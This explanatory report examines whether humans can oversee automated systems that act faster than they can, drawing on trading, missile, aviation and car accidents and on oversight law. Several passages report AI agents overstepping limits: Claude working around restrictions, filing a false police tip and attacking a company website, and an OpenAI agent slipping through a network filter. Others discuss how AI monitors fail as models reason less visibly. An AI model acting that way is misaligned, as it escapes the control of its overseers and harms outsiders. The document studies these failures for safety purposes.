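However, the operator could have seen the road without an alarm. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, so nobody else was there to notice that the operator had stopped watching.

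### Claude on real websites

Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* explains that in most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

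In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, an October 2026 article in Fortune, reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Human reaction speed played no part in that delay, though some of the time may have gone into deciding what to report.

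Finding such actions among ordinary ones is a large task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an earlier search for tests in which models had reached the open internet by mistake. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected it. In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. People reading all 481 million transcripts at the pace of the reviewers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study would have needed about 15,600 years of full-time work.

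Anthropic has since begun to stop some actions automatically, before a person reviews them. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person, who can take as long as necessary to understand what happened. This works only for actions the classifier detects, and an agent may also misuse access it is supposed to have.

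### Comparing the limits

The table puts the cases side by side. Its last column is a judgment, since most of the failures had more than one cause.

| Case | How fast it acted | Fault first visible | When people noticed | How it ended | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | 1.2% fall in half a second | during 13 minutes of selling | unclear | automatic pause | 5.1% fall, soon recovered | design, then speed |
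| Knight Capital | 1,500 trades a second | 89 minutes before opening | at the opening | after 45 minutes | $460 million | understanding and authority |
| Tornado | about 1 minute to decide | when the track appeared | after the launch | missile hit | 2 lives | design and training |
| F/A-18 | fired once a launcher was ready | when the false track appeared | after the launch | missile hit | 1 life | understanding |
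| Lion Air | nose pushed down every 15–20 seconds | on the previous flight | within seconds | crash | 189 lives | understanding and design |
| Ethiopian Airlines | up to 9 seconds per push | soon after take-off | within seconds | motor off after 35 seconds, then on again | 157 lives | design and time to understand |
| Uber test car | 5.6 seconds from detection to impact | up to 5.6 seconds before impact | about 1 second before impact | impact | 1 life | noticing |
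| False police tip | one submission | at once, in the logs | up to two months later | tip marked as spam | little | noticing |

The Flash Crash is the best evidence that human oversight has a speed limit, because its last half second left no time for a considered decision. Missile defence provides further evidence. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force allowed Patriot crews to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for this to be practical, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the consequences of the delay are unknown.

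However, the Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the people at the battery had acted more slowly. They had a minute, about 300 times the fastest human reaction, but lacked the information to use it well. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, and understanding the fault correctly would have helped them far more than speed. None of these accidents happened because a fault moved back and forth faster than a hand could follow. Even in the half-second fall, the price was moving in one direction, and a person would have needed to stop it only once, though very early.

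Design also caused some of the shortage of time. Uber's software took 4.4 of its 5.6 seconds to recognise the danger, then waited another second without warning anyone. Knight's systems produced a useful warning an hour and a half early but sent it to people who had no reason to read it. Better alarms would have given people more time in both cases without slowing the automation.

### When people stepped in

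People have also stopped such faults in time. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them work out what to do. Within minutes, the captain switched off the tail's motor. The problem returned when he switched it on again, so he left it off and flew to Jakarta using the manual wheel.

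Indonesian investigators found that the crew's report after the flight left out much of this, including the shaking control column and the use of the switches. The next crew therefore took off without knowing about a solution that had worked a few hours earlier. Like the first crew, they could act fast enough, but they didn't understand which switch to use.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had a harder decision to make while on duty on 26 September 1983. Just after midnight, a new satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, as Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None*. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and feared retaliation. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would begin with only a handful of missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launch.

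Petrov had several advantages over the Patriot crews. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, which left him some minutes to think. He had a second source of information and reason to distrust a new system. He was also part of the decision process, since the satellites could not launch anything by themselves. But he was partly guessing, and another officer might have guessed differently.

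These examples cannot show how often people succeed or fail. Investigators write long reports about disasters, while a fault that someone corrects in the first minute may leave only a line in a log. The choice of cases also favours failures with good records and clear timelines.

Even a complete count of accidents gives very different rates depending on what the accidents are compared with. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, of which two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board points out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was roughly one shootdown for every 20,000 sorties. Judging the operators would also require knowing how many false tracks they had correctly refused to fire at.

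## How can people keep control of systems faster than they are?

People cannot react much faster than they do, but they can often change a system so that their speed is enough. Engineers can delay irreversible harm or shorten the part of the response that depends on a person.

Both approaches would help the supervisor of the payment agent, which makes 600 payments an hour. The supervisor needs about sixteen minutes to stop a fault, including ten to notice it. Suppose the payments average $200 and the company can afford to lose $20,000. If every payment goes wrong, the loss reaches that sum after ten minutes, six minutes before the supervisor can stop it. The table shows what five changes to the system would do.

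| Change | Effect on the time available | Result if every payment goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent to 300 payments an hour | losses grow half as fast | $20,000 gone after 20 minutes, so the supervisor is in time |
| Hold each payment for 30 minutes | the money leaves later | the supervisor cancels every wrong payment |
| Let the bank recall payments until midnight | the loss stays reversible for longer | the supervisor is in time unless the fault starts late in the evening |
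| Stop automatically after 50 payments to new recipients | nobody has to react first | $10,000 gone after 5 minutes, if all the wrong recipients are new |
| Sound an alarm within 10 seconds | noticing takes 10 seconds instead of 10 minutes | about $12,000 gone after 6 minutes |

### Limits, holds and undo

A limit on force, speed or spending works even if nobody recognises the fault. But it has to apply to the total. If each of a hundred agents may spend $1,000 an hour, a fault they share can still cost $100,000 an hour.

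People can also limit what a system can reach. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026 after AI agents used internet access to act against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the tighter limits probably make some tests less realistic.

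A hold delays the irreversible step, and it must last longer than the oversight time. If the payment agent's hold lasted only ten minutes, payments from the first six minutes of a fault would go out before the supervisor could cancel them, costing $12,000. A hold of any length helps only if someone checks the payments while they wait.

Staged commitment means letting a system do a little, checking the result and then letting it do more. A faulty update to a hundred coding agents can cause 100 wrong actions in 23 seconds. If the company updates one agent first, that agent takes 39 minutes to make as many wrong actions, which is long enough for someone to read a log and cancel the update for the rest. Staged commitment doesn't catch faults that appear only when many agents interact, as the trading programs did in the Flash Crash.

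When an action can be undone, people can have days instead of minutes to correct a fault, provided they notice it in time. A backup kept for 30 days would not help with a fault that people take two months to discover, as happened with Claude's false police tip. The agent must also be unable to delete the backup. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

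### Noticing sooner

Better displays and alarms help people notice and understand a fault sooner. For the payment supervisor, an alarm that saves ten minutes helps far more than a faster stop button. The gain is smaller when the person already knows where to look. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a better arrangement of the evidence saved reviewers only about six seconds per decision.

Preview lets people respond to a fault before it does any damage. For example, an overseer who reads an agent's plan can object before the agent begins. The agent may depart from its plan, however, so a separate program should block any action that the plan doesn't include.

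### Circuit breakers and the market access rule

US share markets pause trading when prices fall past set limits. Regulators lowered those limits after the Flash Crash. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. The market closes for the day if the fall reaches 20 per cent. The index was down about 8.6 per cent at its lowest on the day of the Flash Crash, so the present rule would have stopped trading.

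Individual shares have a faster safeguard. Shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Computers enforce the price limit immediately, and the pause then gives people about as much time as a reviewer needs to read an agent's log.

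A pause gives traders time to think but does not make them willing to buy. The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020, and on 16 March the index still closed about 12 per cent down. China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a system that halted trading for 15 minutes at 5 per cent and closed the market at 7 per cent. The two thresholds were so close together that on 7 January the market reached the second within minutes of reopening. Traders who expect a closure may also rush to sell first, which brings the closure sooner. China suspended the system after four days.

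The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before they reach it. The checks must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks like a mistake. Each broker sets its own limits.

Such a check could have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss. According to the SEC's order, Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted holdings in 45 minutes, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At a steady rate, that is about $2.5 million a second. The account that collected the holdings had a $2 million limit, so enforcing it would have stopped the trading in less than a second. If the holdings up to that point had lost the same percentage of their value as the full amount did, Knight would have lost roughly $140,000 instead of more than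 $460 million.

The market access rule was already in force that morning, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking the controls it required. A limit recorded in an account's settings doesn't slow a system down unless something enforces it.

### A fighter that pulls up by itself

Some harms happen too quickly for a pause to help. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 fighter, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths happen when an undamaged aircraft hits the ground. Pilots can black out in hard turns, and a busy pilot may focus on a target and stop watching the ground. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity.

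The system saved a student pilot in Arizona who blacked out during a hard manoeuvre. It took over at 8,760 feet (2,670 metres) and 652 knots (335 metres a second), according to the aviation site Fighter Sweep. The site estimates that the aircraft could have fallen from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds. At that rate, the student had less than eight seconds left when the system took over. Just under 30 seconds passed between loss of control and full recovery. Because the student was unconscious, only an automatic response could have helped.

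The system waits until the last moment to recover the aircraft because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. Engineers call a needless or early recovery a "nuisance". *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) explains that such recoveries disrupt the flight and weaken pilots' trust in the system.

Automating the step that needs the fastest response lets a system interrupt the pilot less often, because an automatic recovery can start later than a warning could. Suppose an F-16 dives at 45 degrees and 300 metres a second, losing about 212 metres of height each second. If levelling the wings takes one second and the 5g pull uses another 650 metres, the computer must act by about 860 metres above the ground. A pilot who needs two seconds to respond to an alarm would have to hear it at nearly 1,300 metres, so it would also sound during many safe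 dives.

The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked preventing collisions last among their aims, which *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Under the requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or switch the system off. The system must also stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and whenever a part it depends on has failed, so it leaves the pilot to prevent some crashes.

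The automatic ground collision avoidance system has a good record. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Both organisations helped develop it. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If each recovery counts as an independent trial, this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560.

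The method is harder to apply to AI agents. Auto GCAS, which uses no machine learning, relies on a map of the ground, a good model of how the aircraft flies and a manoeuvre that is nearly always safe. Nobody has a comparable map of everything an agent with access to email and company files might damage.

### OpenAI's halt system

The simplest automatic response for an AI agent is to stop it, but even that can take hours. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how, on 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in its network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.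 The total oversight time, from the first successful question to the end of the run, was therefore about 2 hours and 42 minutes.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop them, halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a job must ask a server each time it needs output from the model. When a monitoring program marks the job for stopping, the server refuses its next request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the servers store permissions for a short time instead of checking them anew for each request. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

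Thirty-five seconds is less than 0.5 per cent of the time the September stop took. A reliable stop would have saved far more time than a slightly quicker one. If an automatic stop order had immediately followed the alert, the agent would have been online for less than 13 minutes. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

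How much a model can do in 35 seconds depends on how many copies are running. At the average pace in Zhu and colleagues' logs, a single coding agent would take one or two actions. According to the same Japanese report, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. At the average pace in Zhu and colleagues' logs, those agents would together take about 15,000 actions before the stop took effect.

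The damage those actions could do depends on what the agents can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes several layers of protection. During research, the company keeps its models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. The layers matter because refusing new output doesn't undo earlier actions. If an agent has already started a script that deletes files, the script may keep running until something else stops it.

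Control Room also stops output if it breaks down itself, whereas Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in charge when one of its parts fails. Both choices make sense because halting a research job usually wastes only time and money, while a faulty automatic manoeuvre could crash an aircraft that was flying safely.

Control Room covers research jobs, and OpenAI has separate procedures for the models it offers to the public. Stan reports that experts doubt a single switch can stop a large model once it is in wide use. Such models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control every centre.

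### Automated monitors

An automatic stop needs a trigger. A trigger such as altitude is easy to measure, but judging whether an AI agent is misusing its access requires interpretation. Developers therefore often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, and may block an action or alert a person.

Using a monitor to flag actions for human review can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Reviewing every action of a hundred coding agents would take 168 people. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the actions, two people can check the false alarms. But if it also misses one harmful action in ten, no person will see that action in time. People will find it as late as they would without a monitor, and perhaps later if they have stopped looking.

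UK AISI, which tests leading models before their release, says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also from the institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

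Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. It already uses some of them, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

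A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss one harmful action in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their errors were unrelated. If both read the same misleading text, they may miss nearly the same actions, much as the people at three Patriot posts all accepted the same false track. For now, using monitors alongside limits and backups is safer, because limits and backups still work when nothing detects the fault. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise describes AI monitors working alongside traditional security and network monitoring.

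### Is judgment in advance still oversight?

Spending limits and automatic stops apply decisions that people made earlier, without seeing the case at hand. A critic may say that this is good design but not oversight. People are valuable as overseers partly because they notice what the designers did not foresee, which a threshold cannot do. Uber's one-second delay before braking was also decided in advance, with disastrous results for the woman crossing the road.

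Having a person present doesn't guarantee judgment either. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government computer systems. Because of security rules, Americans called "digital escorts" formally made the changes. The escorts often did not understand the changes and in practice approved them automatically. The article argues that where people approve a system's actions without judging them, an organisation should slow the system or narrow its task until they can review it properly. Otherwise, the article argues, the organisation should admit that the system acts on its own and place more of the responsibility on those who decided what it may do.

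The critic is right about decisions such as benefit claims, where a family may have missed a deadline because of an illness the rules don't mention. The system should hold the refusal until a person has reviewed it, even if that takes days. But almost no fact about the unconscious student would have made it better to let the aircraft crash, so the designers could safely decide for every unconscious pilot.

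An automatic rule can also leave the real decision to a person. A circuit breaker, for example, stops trading for 15 minutes so that people can work out what a share is worth. Such rules are easiest to defend when the automatic action is easy to reverse and someone reviews it soon afterwards.

People can improve a rule after seeing how it works. The requirements for Auto GCAS, for example, include recording data about every activation. But correcting a rule doesn't help people whom a system has already wrongly refused unless somebody also reopens their cases.

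### The rival who does not wait

Another objection is that human review, though valuable, puts a side at too great a disadvantage in a contest. If one side waits for a person and the other doesn't, the slower side may lose before its reviewer has finished reading. The Cipher Brief article makes this case most strongly for computer security. It cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will be one minute in 2028. AI tools can now both find a flaw and write the repair, but a repair that waits four hours for approval could arrive long after the attack.

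Simple arithmetic shows when waiting is worth it. Let *p* be the share of actions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a wrong action and *D* the cost of the delay. Review pays if

p × c × L > D.

Suppose one repair in a hundred breaks the system and costs $50,000, and the reviewer catches two thirds of these bad repairs. Review saves about $330 per repair on average. If waiting for review adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that costs $1 million, the delay costs $100 on average, and the company should wait. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the delay costs $1,000, and the company should install the repair at once.

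A faster rival raises *D* but doesn't reduce the harm from mistakes. Being able to undo repairs does, because a company that can remove a bad repair within minutes loses far less from it. Such a company can install repairs immediately and review them afterwards. This works for a repair to an isolated system but not for a missile strike. The Cipher Brief article also separates reversible from irreversible actions, and says people should stay in charge of most decisions.

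Speed can also hurt the side that has it, as it hurt Knight Capital. A country that removes human review may gain time against an enemy but also shoot down its own aircraft. That risk does little to help the slower side if the faster side makes few mistakes, or if its mistakes mainly harm others.

Rivals can avoid the disadvantage of waiting if they all wait together. A market-wide halt stops every trader at once, so nobody loses business by pausing. Companies and countries that develop AI have no exchange that can halt them all. OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if its own models then advance more slowly. A promise to advocate is much weaker than a halt that an exchange can enforce. A common pause would also protect those who wait only if they could tell whether their rivals had stopped.

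## Do laws and military rules say how much time an overseer needs?

A law can require every company to wait for a human overseer, which few would do if their competitors didn't. But most laws on human oversight list what the overseer should be able to do without specifying how long it may take. The clearest exception is a regulation for cars that steer themselves.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to override the output and halt the system "in a safe state"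 with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 sets no time limit for any of this. A court could read one into the word "effectively", since a stop that comes after the damage is not effective. But a provider could supply a clear manual, a good screen and a working stop button without testing whether someone using all three can stop the system in time.

One paragraph does require a delay, barring anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

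The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, days before the rules were due to take effect. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Article 14*, a page where the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes the law.

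Article 14 will also not apply to many of the fastest machines. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies only a few of the Act's articles to a list of products that includes cars and aircraft, and Article 14 is not one of them. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that under the amendment the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, which includes many robots. The Commission can instead add similar requirements under machinery law. The Act has never covered military systems.

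That leaves mainly decisions about people, and most of those decisions can wait a few days. The danger is that a reviewer will have only six seconds for each case.

### Data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Where an exception applies, people can usually still ask for a human to intervene.

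Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an employer or a bank cannot avoid the rule by having someone click "approve" as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning in 2023, when it found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to remove some drivers from its platform had been little more than symbolic.

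The guidelines set no minimum time, but the duty to consider all the relevant data implies one. If a system decides 600 cases an hour, a single reviewer has six seconds for each, enough to read about 24 words at the average speed of 238 words a minute. Reading a 1,000-word case file takes a little over four minutes, so if every file is that long, the system needs 42 people just to read them. A regulator who knows the number of decisions, the number of reviewers and the length of the files can therefore show that a review was not meaningful without knowing what any reviewer was thinking.

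The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to treating time as a separate requirement. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) tells organisations to give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time". It explains that the right amount depends on the judgment involved, so checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether that person is breaking the law. The paper gives no figures and is not legal guidance.

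Its examples show how employers can take away the time that the law assumes reviewers have. Advisers in Polish job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they had too much work and unclear instructions, and some managers discouraged overrides. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to check the notices but had targets for how many to issue. In both cases, reviewers were short of time because of how their employers had organised the work, not because the system was fast.

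### Weapons

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon.

The directive does mention time in other places. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further instructions. The directive also defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is nearly the same as comparing oversight time with time to irreversible harm, but the directive doesn't require anyone to measure either.

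The directive normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases or ships with people on them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the systems select objects rather than people as targets. The exemption is reasonable for defending against missiles that arrive within 30 seconds, but it means that the weapons with the least time for human judgment during an attack can receive less scrutiny from senior officials beforehand.

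Governments have discussed international rules for years in a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's provisional *Rolling text* (December 2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit how long and where a weapon operates, which types of target it can attack and how many attacks it can make by itself. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it "in a timely manner", that it can deactivate or destroy itself, or both.

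The limit on duration matters because a commander's judgment goes out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target, but it becomes civilian again once they leave. A weapon launched later on the morning's information could hit civilians, even if a person had considered the target carefully. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to ban those that target people. Tanks rarely stop being military, so a decision to attack one stays valid for longer.

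In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By July, according to the ICRC, a new draft had restored a requirement of this kind and kept the one on human judgement and control. But it no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature. The chair later told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

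States disagree mainly about whether such rules should bind them. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban any system that inherently lacks meaningful human control.

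In November a review conference had the chance to start negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*. Even a treaty based on the present wording would leave each state to decide how quickly a "timely" deactivation must work.

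### Ten seconds for a driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets specific times for cars that keep themselves in their lane on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, while the driver is allowed to do other things. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving while it waits. The United Nations (2020) treaty register lists 57 parties to the regulation.

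| Situation | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Collision imminent | brakes or swerves by itself |
| Known event ahead, such as a motorway exit | asks early enough to stop before it if the driver does nothing |
| Unexpected event, such as roadworks | asks as soon as it detects the event |
| No response within 4 seconds | has strengthened the warning by then |
| Still no response after at least 10 seconds | slows to a standstill with its hazard lights on |
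| Severe failure | may start to stop immediately |

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in simulator studies, so it allows for many drivers who are slower than average. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. Under the regulation, a car stopping for an unresponsive driver must aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. A car travelling at full speed must therefore request a takeover at least half a kilometre before a known event.

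The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep, the car could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at full speed, before it begins to stop. This delay is much less dangerous than it sounds because the car is driving itself throughout.

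The regulation works because the car's safety doesn't depend on the driver meeting the deadline. It leaves imminent collisions to the car, gives the driver at least ten seconds in most other cases, and specifies what happens if the driver doesn't respond in that time. The weapons draft has a partial equivalent, an option for weapons that deactivate themselves, but it doesn't specify when they should do so.

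The ten-second figure also stayed the same when the regulation began to allow much higher speeds. The original limit was 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. Drivers don't take longer to respond in a faster car, so they didn't need more time, but the car had to detect problems from further away.

### Green's objection

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring oversight may do harm if people cannot provide it. He examined 41 policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some emphasized that officials could disregard the algorithm, and others required meaningful human input. Green found little reason in the evidence to expect people to do what these policies called for. People often fail to notice an algorithm's errors, and when they do override it, they often make the decision worse.

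The requirement can then be worse than having none. An agency can cite its reviewers to justify an algorithm it could not otherwise defend, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the seller can blame the reviewer. Green wants an agency to show first that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. He also wants the public to be able to examine and approve that case before the agency uses the system. He does not conclude that agencies should keep the algorithms and remove the reviewers.

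The EDPS accepts much of this. It warns against treating human oversight as a safety net for defective systems, and quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the human monitor of a better-performing computer "has been given an impossible task". It also describes an experiment in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals saw recommendations from either an AI system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. More time would probably not have changed this, because they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

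One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. The EDPS takes four from Sterz and colleagues (2024): overseers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override and suitable intentions. Johann Laux, who later wrote *Constitutive vs. Corrective* with Baum, proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. In the EDPS's summary of his principles, organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate overseers, let several people decide together and publish tests of how well oversight works, and affected people could go to court. These measures respond to Green largely by requiring the evidence he demands.

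Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) reply in *Humans in the Loop* that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person can also explain a decision, take responsibility for it, treat someone with dignity or slow the process down. A family refused a benefit may reasonably want a human to hear them, even if the human is no more accurate than the algorithm. This is a good reason to keep people involved in such decisions, but it doesn't justify counting those people as a safety measure.

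The evidence on AI agents suggests that Green's claim about human ability is partly right. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers caught more forbidden requests when they had the full log and spent longer on each request, though they still missed many. People's ability evidently depends on what they see and how long they have. If a law lets the provider decide both, it can produce the empty oversight that Green describes.

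### A number or a standard?

Lawmakers could require a provider to test how long its overseers take and compare the result with the time before irreversible harm. The rule would be

time to irreversible harm ÷ tested oversight time ≥ *k*,

where *k* is a safety margin above 1. The payment agent described earlier would fail. Its supervisor needs 16 minutes and the company reaches its loss limit after 10, so the ratio is about 0.6. If the company held every payment for 30 minutes, it would reach the limit after 40 minutes and the ratio would be 2.5.

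The main advantage of such a rule is that an inspector could apply it before anyone is hurt. Courts usually apply a general standard such as "effective" oversight after an accident, when the fault looks more obvious than it did to the person at the screen. The rule would also reward good design, because a provider that could not make its overseers faster could still pass by adding a hold, a spending limit or a backup.

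The numerator, the time until harm occurs, is harder to establish. Engineers can calculate when a car will reach an obstacle, but an agent with access to email and company files can cause many kinds of harm, some immediately and some after months. The ratio is close to zero for an agent that can delete the only copy of a file, so the rule would forbid the agent to delete files without approval or a backup, which is sensible. Nobody can estimate the numerator for harms that nobody has thought of.

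Test results can also mislead if a provider tests alert volunteers on easy faults or reports an average that hides slow reviewers. Surprise tests during ordinary work would be better. The EDPS describes a model from airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. A provider needs many such tests, because even if reviewers stop 60 out of 60 test faults in time, the true rate of late stops could still be about 5 per cent. The tests also have to count needless stops and missed faults, because a reviewer who rejects everything would look fast.

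General standards leave these difficulties to whoever applies the standard. They suit technologies that change quickly, and they cover faults that no test checks for. But they give little guidance to providers that want to comply, and unwilling providers can argue that almost any arrangement is "appropriate".

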